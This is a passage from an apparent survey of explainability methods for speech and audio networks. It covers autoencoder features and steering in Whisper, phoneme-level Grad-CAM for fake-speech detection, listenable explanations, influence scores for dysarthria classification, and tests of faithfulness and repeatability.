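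To see whether features separate one sound from another, the researchers tried to erase the letter "A" from recordings of five people saying the alphabet. They removed features in order of how well they distinguished "A" from the other vowels, and trained a new classifier after each removal. The letter had almost disappeared once 1,152 features (19%) were removed, but the classifier still recognised the other vowels well until 27% were gone. So some features are specific to "A", but information about this vowel is spread over more than a thousand features.

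The number of features that must be removed depends on the classifier. With a standard setting that discourages large weights, removing 160 to 400 was enough. The researchers prefer the higher figure from an unrestricted classifier because it is better at finding leftover traces, although it was also unstable with so few recordings. In the reverse test, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel. A single feature can be an excellent sign that a sound is present while the network has hundreds of other ways to represent it. Because "erased" means only that a new classifier fails, the experiment doesn't show which features HuBERT would use for any decision.

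### Steering Whisper with features

The steering experiment does involve a decision by the network, namely whether a recording contains speech. Whisper computes a probability that a recording contains no speech, and Aparin and colleagues counted a false detection whenever this probability fell below 0.5 for a recording without speech. They trained a classifier to predict false detections from the features, took the 100 features with the largest weights, and shifted each by a fixed amount in the direction that made a false detection less likely.

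Across three datasets, false detections fell from an average of 37% of recordings to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Shifting the features three times as far nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. In one dataset, part of the improvement came from the autoencoder rather than steering, because replacing Whisper's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions alone lowered false detections from 51% to 36%.

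A follow-up study, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), also took into account Whisper's confidence in its transcripts. Steering 25 features lowered the rate of invented transcripts from 73% to 14% for the small model, and steering 10 features in each of two layers lowered it from 87% to 27% for the large one. Steering made English transcripts slightly less accurate and Mandarin ones much less accurate, with the small model's character error rate on one Mandarin dataset rising from 22% to 79%. The autoencoder's training data had included no Chinese speech.

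The follow-up also compares steering with an older method that switches off certain attention heads in the decoder. On one set of city sounds, the large model invented text for 96% of recordings. Switching off the heads lowered this to 24%, and steering the encoder's features lowered it to 20%. Both harmed English transcription by a similar amount. Since two different interventions reduce the error by similar amounts, the success of either one doesn't prove that it acts on the cause.

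### From a list of features to one decision

A trained autoencoder provides a dictionary of features for a layer, but it doesn't identify which features produced a particular answer. The steering features are the ones that best predict false detections across thousands of recordings, but many of them may be inactive or irrelevant in any one recording.

To explain one decision, we need each active feature's effect on the class score for that recording. Attribution patching can estimate it. For a feature with value z_j and direction w_j, the effect of having the feature rather than not is roughly

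effect_j ≈ z_j · (w_j · ∂m/∂h)

Suppose the gradient of the score for "stop" in the two-neuron example is (0.5, 0.3). Hiss then contributes 2 · (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6, and voicing contributes 1 · (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2. Removing the top features and rerunning the network would test these estimates, including for features that can substitute for each other.

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) measures such effects in text models and finds that an average of 3.3 features per layer accounts for much of the effect on each emotion's score. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, come closest to doing this for speech. They studied four audio-language models that often fail to use tone of voice, for example when the same words can be a question or a statement. In most of the model and task combinations they tested, the correct category could be read from a late layer, but the answers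 did not make full use of it. They ranked autoencoder features by their estimated effect on the answer, and editing a few dozen was enough to push a model towards the chosen category. On the emotion tasks, some of the top features also varied with acoustic cues known to signal excitement in a voice.

Peng and Nuchged say, however, that their interventions bias a model towards one category instead of selectively restoring the right answer. An edit that makes a model answer "question" doesn't explain why it answered "statement" before.

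An explanation also has to account for what the dictionary leaves out. The difference between the real vector and the rebuilt one, h − ĥ, also passes through the network and can affect the answer. The follow-up study measured its effect by replacing Whisper's vectors with rebuilt ones, without steering, and averaging the results over the encoder's layers. On clean English audiobooks, the small model's word error rate rose only from 3.5% to 3.7%, but the large model's roughly tripled, from 2.1% to 6.6%. On one Mandarin dataset, the small model's character error rate rose from 22% to 30%. The difference should therefore get its own score, and if that score is large, the named features don't explain the decision.

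The features also need reliable names, which automatic methods don't yet provide for speech. Aparin and colleagues had one model describe the sounds that activated each feature and another summarise the descriptions. This method labelled a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

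## Translating relevance scores into phonemes, acoustic cues, sound and similar examples

Sparse autoencoder features need names before people can understand explanations built from them, and saliency maps also need interpretation. A map over a spectrogram marks a stretch of time and a band of frequencies, but a person still has to work out which sound is there and which aspect of it mattered. Few people can read spectrograms well enough to do this.

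In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) used six gradient-based methods to explain the decisions of a network that detects Parkinson's disease, which often affects speech early on. The network, built on HuBERT, was 81% accurate on recordings of 50 patients and 50 healthy people. When the researchers kept only the parts of a recording that an explanation highlighted, the network became more confident in 65% to 79% of cases, depending on the method. Removing those parts lowered the class score by only 0.001 to 0.013 on average, which the researchers attribute to the network's generally small logits.

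The researchers conclude that the maps are faithful but that people can't easily interpret them. Different methods highlighted different parts of the same spectrogram, and the researchers could say only that the maps favoured high frequencies, perhaps because of particular phonemes. They did not consult any doctors. They suggest dividing the maps into phonemes or turning them into sound, and other researchers have since tried both.

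Translating relevance scores into phonemes or acoustic cues can't correct scores that mark the wrong part of the input. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility* (2023) describes a test in which researchers altered parts of recordings and images until a classifier changed its answer. The explanation methods they examined often failed to mark the altered parts.

### Phonemes

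Scores for whole words, which people rated as fairly plausible for spoken commands, are of little use for a fake-speech detector, because the flaw may lie in a single vowel. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, give each phoneme a score instead, using Grad-CAM. For a layer whose feature maps A_k(t) run over T time steps, Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score f over each map. It then uses these averages to weight the maps:

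α_k = (1/T) · Σ_t ∂f/∂A_k(t)

G(t) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(t))

Suppose one map has activations of 2, 0 and 1 at three time steps and an average gradient of 0.2, and another has activations of 0, 3 and 0 and an average gradient of −0.1. The weighted sums are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, so the final scores are 0.4, 0 and 0.2.

Taylor and colleagues compute one set of scores for "fake" and another for "genuine". Whisper transcribes the recording, and a forced aligner finds where each phoneme in the transcript begins and ends. A phoneme's score is the average of G(t) over its time steps. Pauses get scores too, which matters because fake-speech detectors often use silence.

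Grad-CAM suits this detector unusually well. The detector passes the output of WavLM, a model similar to HuBERT, through one convolutional block, averages the result over time and takes a weighted sum. If A_k is the output that is averaged, then before Grad-CAM removes negative values, each time step's score is exactly its contribution to the logit, apart from a constant. But WavLM is a transformer, so a high score on an [s] may still reflect evidence from elsewhere in the recording.

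The researchers applied the method to 680,774 recordings from ASVspoof 5, a dataset with fakes from 16 systems that the detector had not seen in training. The detector's equal error rate, the point where its miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, was 8.5%. They then tested whether a phoneme's "fake" score depended on the system that made the fake. It did for all 25 of the highest-scoring phonemes, but with over 500,000 fakes, even trivial differences would be statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative. Differences between systems explained 13.5% of the variation in scores for the vowel of "go", 11.5% for the vowel of "bed" and 10.1% for [s]. These effects are medium-sized on the researchers' scale and leave most of the variation unexplained.

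The detector doesn't seem to rely on a single phoneme. This may help explain why the attention-based study of fake speech ranked vowels and consonants differently on its two datasets, which contained different fakes.

Scores for pauses also depended on which system generated the fake. The system explained 10.2% of the variation in "genuine" scores for non-speech, but only 4.3% of the variation in "fake" scores. For fakes from one system, about 25% of the total "genuine" score and 21% of the "fake" score fell on non-speech, compared with 7% and 8% for another system whose fakes the detector caught about as often. Longer pauses would increase these shares even if each time step scored the same, so comparing the systems also requires knowing how much of each recording is non-speech.

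The sounds that best separated the "fake" and "genuine" scores also varied by speaker. They included /l/, /b/ and the vowel of "father" for one speaker, and "sh" and the vowels of "go" and "bird" for another. The detector's confidence that a recording was fake also differed between men and women for 15 of the 16 systems. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the detector adapts to each speaker. The differences could also come from the fakes, since a system may imitate some people's vowels worse than others'.

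"Genuine" scores also tended to peak near the boundaries between phonemes, and "fake" scores in the middle. Peaks near a boundary were typically 10 to 15 milliseconds from it, while peaks inside a phoneme were typically 37 to 56 milliseconds from the nearest boundary. WavLM produces one vector every 20 milliseconds, so this is a difference of one or two vectors, and small errors in locating the boundaries could obscure it.

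The phoneme boundaries come from software that makes mistakes. Whisper sometimes writes a likely word in place of an unlikely one, as it did with "white lice", so the scores go to phonemes that nobody spoke. Strongly synthetic speech should cause more of these errors, so some of the differences between fakes may come from the transcription and alignment rather than the detector. Taylor and colleagues have not yet removed high-scoring phonemes to see whether the detector changes its answer, or tested whether the explanations help people. The phoneme scores are easier to read than a heat map, but they are no better supported until someone runs these tests.

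### Measured voice qualities

A phoneme label also doesn't show whether the network responded to the loudness of a vowel, its pitch or something else. Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025), in *Beyond Saliency*, measure such qualities for emotion recognition. Their network reached 63% accuracy on CREMA-D, a dataset in which 91 actors speak 12 sentences with different emotions. They made one saliency map by masking patches of the spectrogram and another with a variant of LRP. They then ranked windows of 0.15 seconds by total relevance and measured the qualities of the voice in the top five.

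The measurements include loudness in sones (a unit of perceived loudness), pitch, and the ratio of harmonics to noise, which is low in breathy or hoarse voices. They also include jitter and shimmer, which are irregularities in the timing and strength, respectively, of successive vocal fold vibrations. According to research on emotional speech that Nasr and colleagues cite, all five should be high in angry and happy voices and low in sad ones.

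In correctly classified recordings, the LRP windows had an average loudness of 2.03 sones for anger and 0.19 for sadness. This fits the theory, but angry recordings are louder in general, so almost any choice of windows would show this difference. Nasr and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over the full clip from the average over the salient windows.

| Emotion | Loudness (sones) | Shimmer (dB) | Jitter (percentage points) | Pitch (semitones) | Harmonics-to-noise ratio (dB) |
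| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angry | +0.43 | 0.00 | +0.11 | −2.55 | −3.00 |
| Happy | +0.06 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +6.79 | +1.63 |
| Fear | +0.02 | +0.23 | +0.24 | +3.25 | +0.40 |
| Neutral | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.09 | +1.96 | +0.90 |
| Sad | +0.03 | −0.045 | −0.11 | −0.69 | −0.12 |

Happy recordings fit the theory on all five measures, and sad ones on all but loudness. For anger, only loudness and jitter rose. Shimmer did not change, and pitch and the harmonics-to-noise ratio fell, although both were expected to rise. The researchers describe the results as generally in line with expectations, which is fair for happiness and sadness but overstates the fit for anger.

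The pitch figures may also reflect how much of the sound was unvoiced. The average for sadness was 3.8 semitones above 27.5 Hz, or about 34 Hz, well below the 110 Hz of an average man's voice. Most likely, many windows contained no voiced sound and were counted as zero. The figure of −2.55 for anger could then mean that the map highlighted hissing consonants rather than lower voices.

A comparison with random windows would be more useful than one with the full clip, because a full clip includes quiet stretches that any energy-based map would exclude. Nasr and colleagues made the comparison with random windows but reported the result only for jitter, which was higher than in those windows for anger and lower for sadness. For the other measures, we can't tell whether the maps did better than chance.

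The acoustic cues in an explanation also depend on the method used to produce the relevance map. With the LRP variant, the salient windows of happy recordings had a higher average pitch than those of fearful ones (20.4 versus 14.5 semitones), whereas masking reversed the order (11.9 versus 26.8). A listener told only that "the network noticed the high pitch" would not know that another method gave a different result.

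Nasr and colleagues also found that the cues separated the emotions less well in misclassified recordings. Loudness was almost the same for anger (0.45) and sadness (0.43), and shimmer was higher for sadness. They take this as evidence that the explanations reveal when the network goes wrong, but the full recordings might have revealed this just as well. An actor who plays anger quietly produces a quiet recording whichever windows we measure, and the network may misclassify it for that reason.

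A larger problem is that the test scores maps by how well they agree with theories of human emotion. If the network recognised anger from a click in the microphone, a faithful map would highlight the click and fail the test. The test therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. We could test faithfulness by changing the loudness or pitch of the selected windows and checking whether the network's classification changes, as the experiments with altered voices did for whole recordings.

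### Sound

We can listen to the part of a recording that a saliency map highlights. Software multiplies the spectrogram by the map, which acts as a filter, and converts the result back into a waveform. The conversion needs the phase, the position of each sine wave within its cycle, which a spectrogram of energies leaves out. Most methods copy the phase from the original recording. Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) built such filters from Grad-CAM and a second gradient method for a network that recognises acoustic scenes.

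A filtered recording can be hard to listen to if the map consists of scattered dots. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, avoid this by building explanations from whole spectral patterns. They first learn a dictionary of about 100 patterns from the training recordings, using a method that approximates each spectrogram X as a product of two matrices without negative numbers:

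X ≈ W · H

Each column of W is a pattern, such as the spectrum of a bark, and each row of H gives the strength of one pattern over time. A second network, the interpreter, takes the classifier's hidden layers as input and predicts H. It is trained so that the predicted H reconstructs the recording and a weighted sum of the pattern strengths reproduces the classifier's output.

The weights show how much each pattern contributes to the answer. If three patterns contribute 2, 0.5 and −1, dividing by the largest absolute value gives relevances of 1, 0.25 and −0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the listener hears only the first two patterns, because the third pattern's relevance is below the threshold.

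However, these contributions explain the interpreter's output, not the classifier's. On a dataset of 50 environmental sounds, the interpreter's top answer matched the classifier's only 66% of the time. In the other third of cases, the explanation listeners hear comes from a network that would have given a different answer. A deletion test gives some evidence that the selected patterns also matter to the classifier. Removing them from the recording lowered the classifier's probability by a median of 0.113, while removing random patterns had almost no effect.

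Fifteen people compared explanations from *Listen to Interpret* with those from SLIME, a version of LIME that switches segments of the spectrogram on and off. They heard ten recordings of New York street noise, saw which sound the classifier had predicted, and rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched that sound in the recording. They preferred *Listen to Interpret* for music, dogs and alarms, and SLIME for machinery impacts, but had no clear preference for human voices. Parekh and colleagues caution that such ratings don't measure faithfulness, which needs a separate test.

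Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, put the classifier itself into the training of the explanation. Their method, L-MAC, trains a decoder that reads the classifier's hidden layers and produces a mask M over the spectrogram X. The decoder minimises

λ_in · L(M ⊙ X) − λ_out · L((1 − M) ⊙ X) + R(M)

where L is low when the classifier gives its original answer a high probability. The first term rewards masks that keep enough sound for the classifier to repeat its answer. The second rewards masks that leave too little outside for it to do so, and R(M) favours small masks. Since the mask applies to a full spectrogram, people can listen to the result even if the classifier uses a Mel spectrogram, which can't be turned back into the original sound exactly.

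An optional second stage of training makes the explanations sound better by pulling the masked spectrogram towards the original. The selective version applies this only to recordings whose mask already resembles the original. Fifteen people rated the versions, considering both sound quality and the match with the classifier's answer. The faithfulness figures below are the shares of mixed recordings in which the classifier's confidence rose when it received only the selected sound.

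| Method | Confidence rises | Rating, four demonstration clips | Rating, five new clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-MAC | 60.6% | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| L-MAC with second stage | 37.6% | 59.8 | 66.7 |
| L-MAC with selective second stage | 45.9% | 63.7 | 67.2 |
| *Listen to Interpret* | 5.0% | 55.1 | 50.8 |

The second stage raised the ratings by at most five points and lowered the first measure of faithfulness by 15 to 23 percentage points. Paissan and colleagues call the loss slight, but that word better fits the change in another measure, the drop in the class score when the selected sound is removed, which went from 0.39 to 0.34 or 0.37. With 15 people and nine clips, the gain in ratings could be due to chance, so there is little reason to accept any loss of faithfulness for it.

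The trade-off arises because a classifier may need only part of a sound. For example, it may recognise a dog from the first instant of a bark. A faithful explanation would then contain only a short, unpleasant click, but listeners asked to match the explanation to the dog will prefer the whole bark. Parekh and colleagues also point out that separating out a clean sound and explaining a decision are different tasks.

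L-MAC passed a check that Grad-CAM failed. When Paissan and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, L-MAC's masks soon lost their original focus, while Grad-CAM's maps stayed practically the same. A map that barely changes when the weights are randomized can't depend much on what the network learned. The result comes from one classifier of environmental sounds, but Taylor and colleagues' phoneme scores should undergo the same check.

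Both user studies compared one kind of sound with another. In a later version of the AudioMNIST study, Becker and colleagues compared audible explanations with visual ones and found that people interpreted the audible ones better. This supports the idea of listening to explanations, at least for spoken digits.

Neither *Listen to Interpret* nor L-MAC has been shown to explain decisions about what people say or how they say it. Speech appeared in the first study mainly as one category of street noise and in the second as background interference. Masks may also be especially misleading for speech, because a detailed enough mask could shape steady noise into the formants of a word. Both the network and a listener might then recognize a word that came from the mask. Applying the same mask to plain noise would be an easy way to check for this.

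If the audio explanation for "stop" plays back most of the word, a listener will probably approve of it without learning whether the hiss or the vowel decided the network's answer. Listening seems more promising for checking whether the network used a voice or the background noise, because a listener can hear the difference immediately.

### Similar training examples

A doctor who hears only the part of a patient's speech that was relevant to the classification has nothing to compare it with. Comparison is useful for dysarthria, a group of speech disorders caused by impaired control of the speech muscles, because its severity is continuous and clinicians disagree about where one level ends and the next begins. They also describe speech in terms such as breathiness or imprecise consonants, which are hard to find in a heat map. Hearing other speakers with mild and moderate dysarthria could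 help them judge whether a network's label of "moderate" is reasonable.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dys-XAI*, therefore explain a classification by finding the training recordings that influenced it. Training reduces a network's loss, a number that is high when the correct answer gets a low probability. Each training recording i changes the weights in the direction that reduces its own loss. If the same change would reduce the loss for a test recording t, then i supports the correct answer for t. Adding this up over versions of the network saved during training gives the influence:

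I(i, t) = Σ_m ∇ℓ_m(x_t) · ∇ℓ_m(x_i)

Here ∇ℓ_m is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in saved version m. If the gradients are (1, 2) for the test recording and (2, 1) for a training recording, that version adds 1 · 2 + 2 · 1 = 4 to the training recording's score. A training recording with a gradient of (−1, −1) gets −3 instead, so it counts against the correct answer.

The formula uses the correct answer, which may differ from the network's answer. For a misclassified recording, it finds examples that would have helped the network get it right, not ones that explain its mistake. A clinic also could not apply the formula, because it would not know the correct answer in advance. Using the network's answer instead would solve both problems.

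The researchers used TORGO, a dataset of 17,587 recordings from eight speakers with dysarthria and seven without. To test the influence scores, they removed the 20% of training recordings with the highest or lowest average influence on one severity level, retrained the classifier, and measured its accuracy on that level.

| Severity | All training recordings | Without the most supportive 20% | Without the most opposing 20% |
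| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 5.5% | 0.3% | 17.6% |
| Moderate | 36.8% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Severe | 72.3% | 43.1% | 81.1% |

Removing the most supportive recordings lowered accuracy on typical speech from 93.7% to 80.0%. Removing 20% at random changed accuracy by less than two points on every level. Wu and colleagues conclude that the scores identify the recordings that matter, and that the opposing recordings include noisy or mislabelled cases.

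The balance between severity levels could explain much of this. All three levels of dysarthria make up about a third of TORGO, so 20% of the training set could include most of the moderate recordings. A classifier trained without them would stop predicting "moderate". Removing recordings that oppose "moderate" would make it predict that level more often, which raises accuracy on moderate speech even if nothing was wrong with the removed recordings. A better control would remove recordings at random while matching the proportions removed from each level in the test. The test also uses average influence over a whole level, so it doesn't show whether the examples chosen for one patient explain that patient's classification.

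The classifier in this study is also much simpler than a deep network, with a single layer that takes Mel features. This lets us see what the influence score measures. Leaving aside the constant terms, each product of gradients splits into two factors:

∇ℓ(x_t) · ∇ℓ(x_i) = (e_t · e_i) · (x_t · x_i)

The vector e contains the classifier's errors (its probabilities minus the correct ones), and x contains the features. The first factor is always positive when two recordings have the same label. Recordings of the same severity support each other most, but this is partly a result of how the method works. Average influence also fell with distance between labels, from 1,028 for neighbouring levels to −642 for levels two apart and −2,561 for levels three apart, which suggests the classifier learned something about the order of the levels.

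The formula also shows how a training recording can rank high without sounding similar to the test recording. Large errors or large feature values can raise its influence on many test recordings at once. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in severe cases, many of which had nearly the same five top examples. Several of those examples were silent, even though the researchers had tried to remove silence. The silent files seem to come from speakers with severe dysarthria, so the classifier may have learned to associate silence with the "severe" label. Near-silence also produces large negative values in a log spectrogram, which could have raised the files' scores further.

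This is valuable to a developer, who can easily recognise and remove a silent file, but not to a clinician who wants to hear a comparable patient. A method could choose examples that sound more alike by dividing out the size of the gradients, but if silence did influence the classification, those examples would hide its influence.

Wu and colleagues have not tested the explanations with clinicians. Even when the examples are well chosen, the listener has to guess what two recordings have in common. A clinician might hear the same slurred consonants in both when the classifier had matched them on background hum. TORGO also has only one severity label per speaker, so a recording labelled "severe" may contain a word that the speaker pronounced clearly.

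## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and repeatable

Researchers look for errors in an attribution by comparing it with how the network responds to changes in the recording, or with a record of where the evidence was. They also alter or retrain the network and check whether the attribution changes when it should.

### Removing sound and restoring it

The insertion test reverses the deletion test, starting with an empty recording and restoring the parts in order of rank. As Sarpong and Commey explain, a good ranking makes the class score fall faster under deletion and rise faster under insertion than a random order does. Researchers usually report the area under each curve.

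Deletion tests whether the top-ranked parts are necessary for the classification, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. A correct explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other. In the command "Louder, turn it up", either "louder" or "up" was enough to give "increase" a probability of 0.9. Restoring "louder" to a silent recording raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, but deleting it from the full recording does not change it.

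*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a network that predicts the sentiment of an utterance from several kinds of input. On 728 utterances, deleting the top-ranked parts lowered the probability of the predicted class much more than deleting random parts did (areas of 0.137 and 0.024). But keeping only the top-ranked parts changed the predicted sentiment strength more than keeping only random parts did (0.180 and 0.166). The explanations identified parts the network needed, but those parts were not enough to reproduce the predicted strength.

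Both tests also feed the network damaged recordings. Conti and colleagues limited their main analysis to the first 20% of the spectrogram because further deletion left too little speech for the translations to be meaningful. García-Peguinho and colleagues point out that a deletion test favours explanations computed with the same filler as the test, and that the shape of a gap can reveal the answer. If the deleted region follows a word's formants, the network may recognise the word from the gap. Ranjan and colleagues sensibly describe their curves for LEAF-X as proxy evidence rather than proof.

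A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids giving a network unfamiliar input. Researchers delete the top-ranked parts from every recording, train a new network on the result, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after random deletions. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, although each point on the accuracy curve requires training another network. However, ROAR measures the accuracy of the retrained network instead of the one being explained. If the original relied on the [s] of "stop", a retrained network could learn to recognise the word from its vowel, so accuracy would hardly fall even though the explanation was right to rank the [s] highly.

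### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Infidelity also tests their size, by checking how well they predict the effect of a change to the recording:

INFD = E_I[(Σ_i I_i · φ_i − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here, I is a change subtracted from the recording x, φ_i is the attribution per unit of input i, and E_I is the average over many such changes. The first term is the predicted fall in the class score and the second is the actual fall, so lower infidelity is better.

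The result depends on which changes we try. In the earlier example of the hiss in "stop", the score stops rising once the hiss reaches a strength of 1. At a strength of 2, the gradient is 0, but the average gradient along the path from silence is 0.5.

| Change to the hiss | Actual fall in the score | Fall predicted by the gradient | Fall predicted by the average gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
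| Softened by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Removed completely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient has lower infidelity than the average gradient for small changes to the input, but higher infidelity for removal. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the researchers also report which changes they used.

### Marked phonemes and planted cues

Some datasets mark where each phoneme, word or sound event occurs, so researchers can measure how much of an attribution falls inside the marked region. The LIME study on TIMIT did this with phonemes. The measurement is useful if the network used the marked sound, but the marks alone can't establish that it did.

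Suppose a network has to distinguish "see" from "sue". Speakers often round their lips for the vowel of "sue" while still producing the [s], which lowers the frequency of the hiss, so a network could choose the right word from the [s] alone. A faithful map would then mark the [s]. This map would fail a test of agreement with phonetic knowledge, and an incorrect map that marked the vowel would pass, because a phonetician would expect the evidence to be in the vowel's second formant.

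An explanation can also mark the formants without being faithful, because any method that favours loud regions will mark them. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that measuring overlap with human annotations mixes plausibility with faithfulness.

Bolaños and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing tasks in which the answer should depend only on the marked event, such as detecting the word "little". They also left out recordings that the network misclassified, because those errors may come from sound outside the marked region. This precaution is reasonable, but correct answers can also depend on sound outside the region.

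Planting a cue in the recordings gives much stronger evidence that an explanation is right than checking whether it agrees with phonetics. When Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to the "happy" recordings, the network's score for recognising "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is chance. The coughs must have caused the improvement, so we know without looking at any explanation that the network used them. An explanation that locates the cough is therefore right about the network. This test covers only short, separate sounds, so a method that finds a cough may still miss a tone of voice that extends over the whole sentence.

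### Criteria that disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how completely these tests can disagree. The paper is not specific to speech, but we can treat the four inputs in its example as segments of a recording. With all four audible, the class score is 20. Silencing only segment 1 lowers it by 12, only segment 2 by 3, only segment 3 by 2, and only segment 4 by 1. The network also responds to combinations of segments. Segments 1 and 2 alone give a score of 1, 2 and 3 give 7, 3 and 4 give 6, and 1 and 4 give 5. The table compares three explanations of the same answer.

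| Attributions for segments 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall after removing the top two (higher is better) | Fall after keeping only the top two (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

Each explanation does best on one of the three tests. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of silencing any single segment, but it does worst on the other two tests.

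Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria measure different things, and that none is a faulty measurement of the others. An attribution can serve as a prediction of how the score will change, a list of parts that the network needs, or a list of parts that are enough for the answer, and each use calls for a different test. The choice of test should therefore depend on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to know whether a fake-speech detector can work without pauses needs the removal test, even if the explanation predicts small changes well.

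This argument doesn't explain every disagreement. Two deletion tests that use different fillers can rank explanations differently, even though they are meant to test the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of filler is part of the question or part of the measurement.

Older studies, also not specific to speech, found similar disagreements in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that the method ranked highest by one measure often ranks lowest by another. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

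In at least one audio study, two tests of explanations clearly disagreed. Bolaños and colleagues had a network count the kicks in sequences of drum sounds. SHAP explained this network best according to a deletion score, but did worst when explanations were compared with the known positions of the kicks. The comparison with known positions seems more trustworthy here. When the researchers marked only the first quarter of a second of each kick, where most of its energy lies, the best method's score on this comparison rose almost to 1 and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

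Bolaños and colleagues also object that deletion can make parts of the input seem important when they carry no information about the answer. For instance, a network might use a stretch of background hum to subtract the hum from a word. Deleting that stretch would change the class score, even though it contains no part of the word. This is a fault if the explanation should locate the word, but not if it should show what the network used.

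### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replace the trained weights with random numbers, either all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in one layer at a time, and compute the explanation again. The randomized network has lost what it learned, so its explanation should be different. For example, the gradient of f(x) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 consists of the weights w_1 and w_2, so it has to change when they do.

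According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of published results, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP with the ε rule pass. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals, fails. Results for Grad-CAM vary between versions.

The result can depend on whether we compare the maps with or without their signs. Suppose a loud sample has a value of 1 and a quiet one 0.1. The trained network has gradients of 2 and 1 for them, and the randomised network has −1.5 and 1. Gradient times input gives 2 and 0.1 for the trained network, and −1.5 and 0.1 for the randomised one. A picture that ignores signs shows the loud sample as bright and the quiet one as dark for both networks, but the loud sample's scores have opposite signs.

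Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, found this effect in images. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that trained and random networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly traced the similarity to ignoring the signs of the attributions and to pixels that equalled the baseline, whose attribution is always zero. After they corrected for both, the Integrated Gradients attributions of the two networks were uncorrelated.

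*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that multiplying a saliency map by the input copies the input's structure into the map, whatever the model's weights. The paper also found that conclusions from images don't carry over directly to text, so they may not carry over to speech either.

LIME always returns some set of weights, so a single explanation of an untrained network shows very little. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) therefore examined many explanations of ten untrained music networks and found that a version of LIME did not consistently favour any instrument, which is the correct result.

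A method that fails this test is probably not explaining the network, but passing is only weak evidence that it is. A map that marked the samples with the least effect on each network's output would also pass, because it would change with the weights. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of time series, adds that the outcome depends on the data, so the test isn't enough on its own to rank methods.

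### Small changes and repeated runs

The weight test checks that an explanation changes when the network does. We also want it to stay much the same when nothing important has changed. Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in an attribution when the recording changes by no more than a set amount. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) shows that an adversary can distort audio explanations while the network's prediction stays the same.

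Some methods, such as LIME and sampled Shapley values, use random masks, so they can give different results for the same recording and network. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that changing only the random seed of an explanation method could change its explanation of an image. This variation did not show up in average accuracy over the dataset, so a good average score does not guarantee that any one explanation is repeatable.

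### Nine copies of one network

Shen and colleagues ran the most thorough test of repeatability for speech. They trained wav2vec2-base, the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, nine times on each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. For the gender and speaker tasks, they used 12,040 recordings from Common Voice, 301 from each of 40 speakers. For the intent task, they used Fluent Speech Commands, with separate output layers for the action, the object and the location. They froze the convolutional blocks so that all nine networks passed the same vectors to their transformer blocks.

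They compared four attribution methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and leave-one-out (which they call feature ablation). They applied each method to the waveform, the spectrogram and the output of the convolutional blocks. For the waveform, they masked 10 milliseconds at a time because masking single samples would have taken too long. Silence was the baseline for every method that needs one.

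To compare two networks, they took the highest-scoring 20% of each attribution and measured the overlap:

ISA = (1/N) · Σ_n |T_i,n ∩ T_j,n| / |T_i,n|

ISA stands for inter-seed agreement, T_i,n is the set of top-ranked positions in recording n for network i, and N is the number of recordings. If a recording has 50 positions, each network's top 20% contains ten. If two networks share four of those positions, their overlap is 0.4. Two random rankings would share two on average, for an overlap of 0.2. Nine networks form 36 pairs, and the researchers report the median across them.

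Most overlaps were low, and without averaging, nearly every combination of method, task and input stayed below 0.6. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable method, but its overlap did not exceed 0.5 for most tasks. Its best result was a median of about 0.7 for gender, using the output of the convolutional blocks, though the overlap varied widely between pairs. LIME was barely above chance in most cases. The choice of method generally mattered more than the form of the input.

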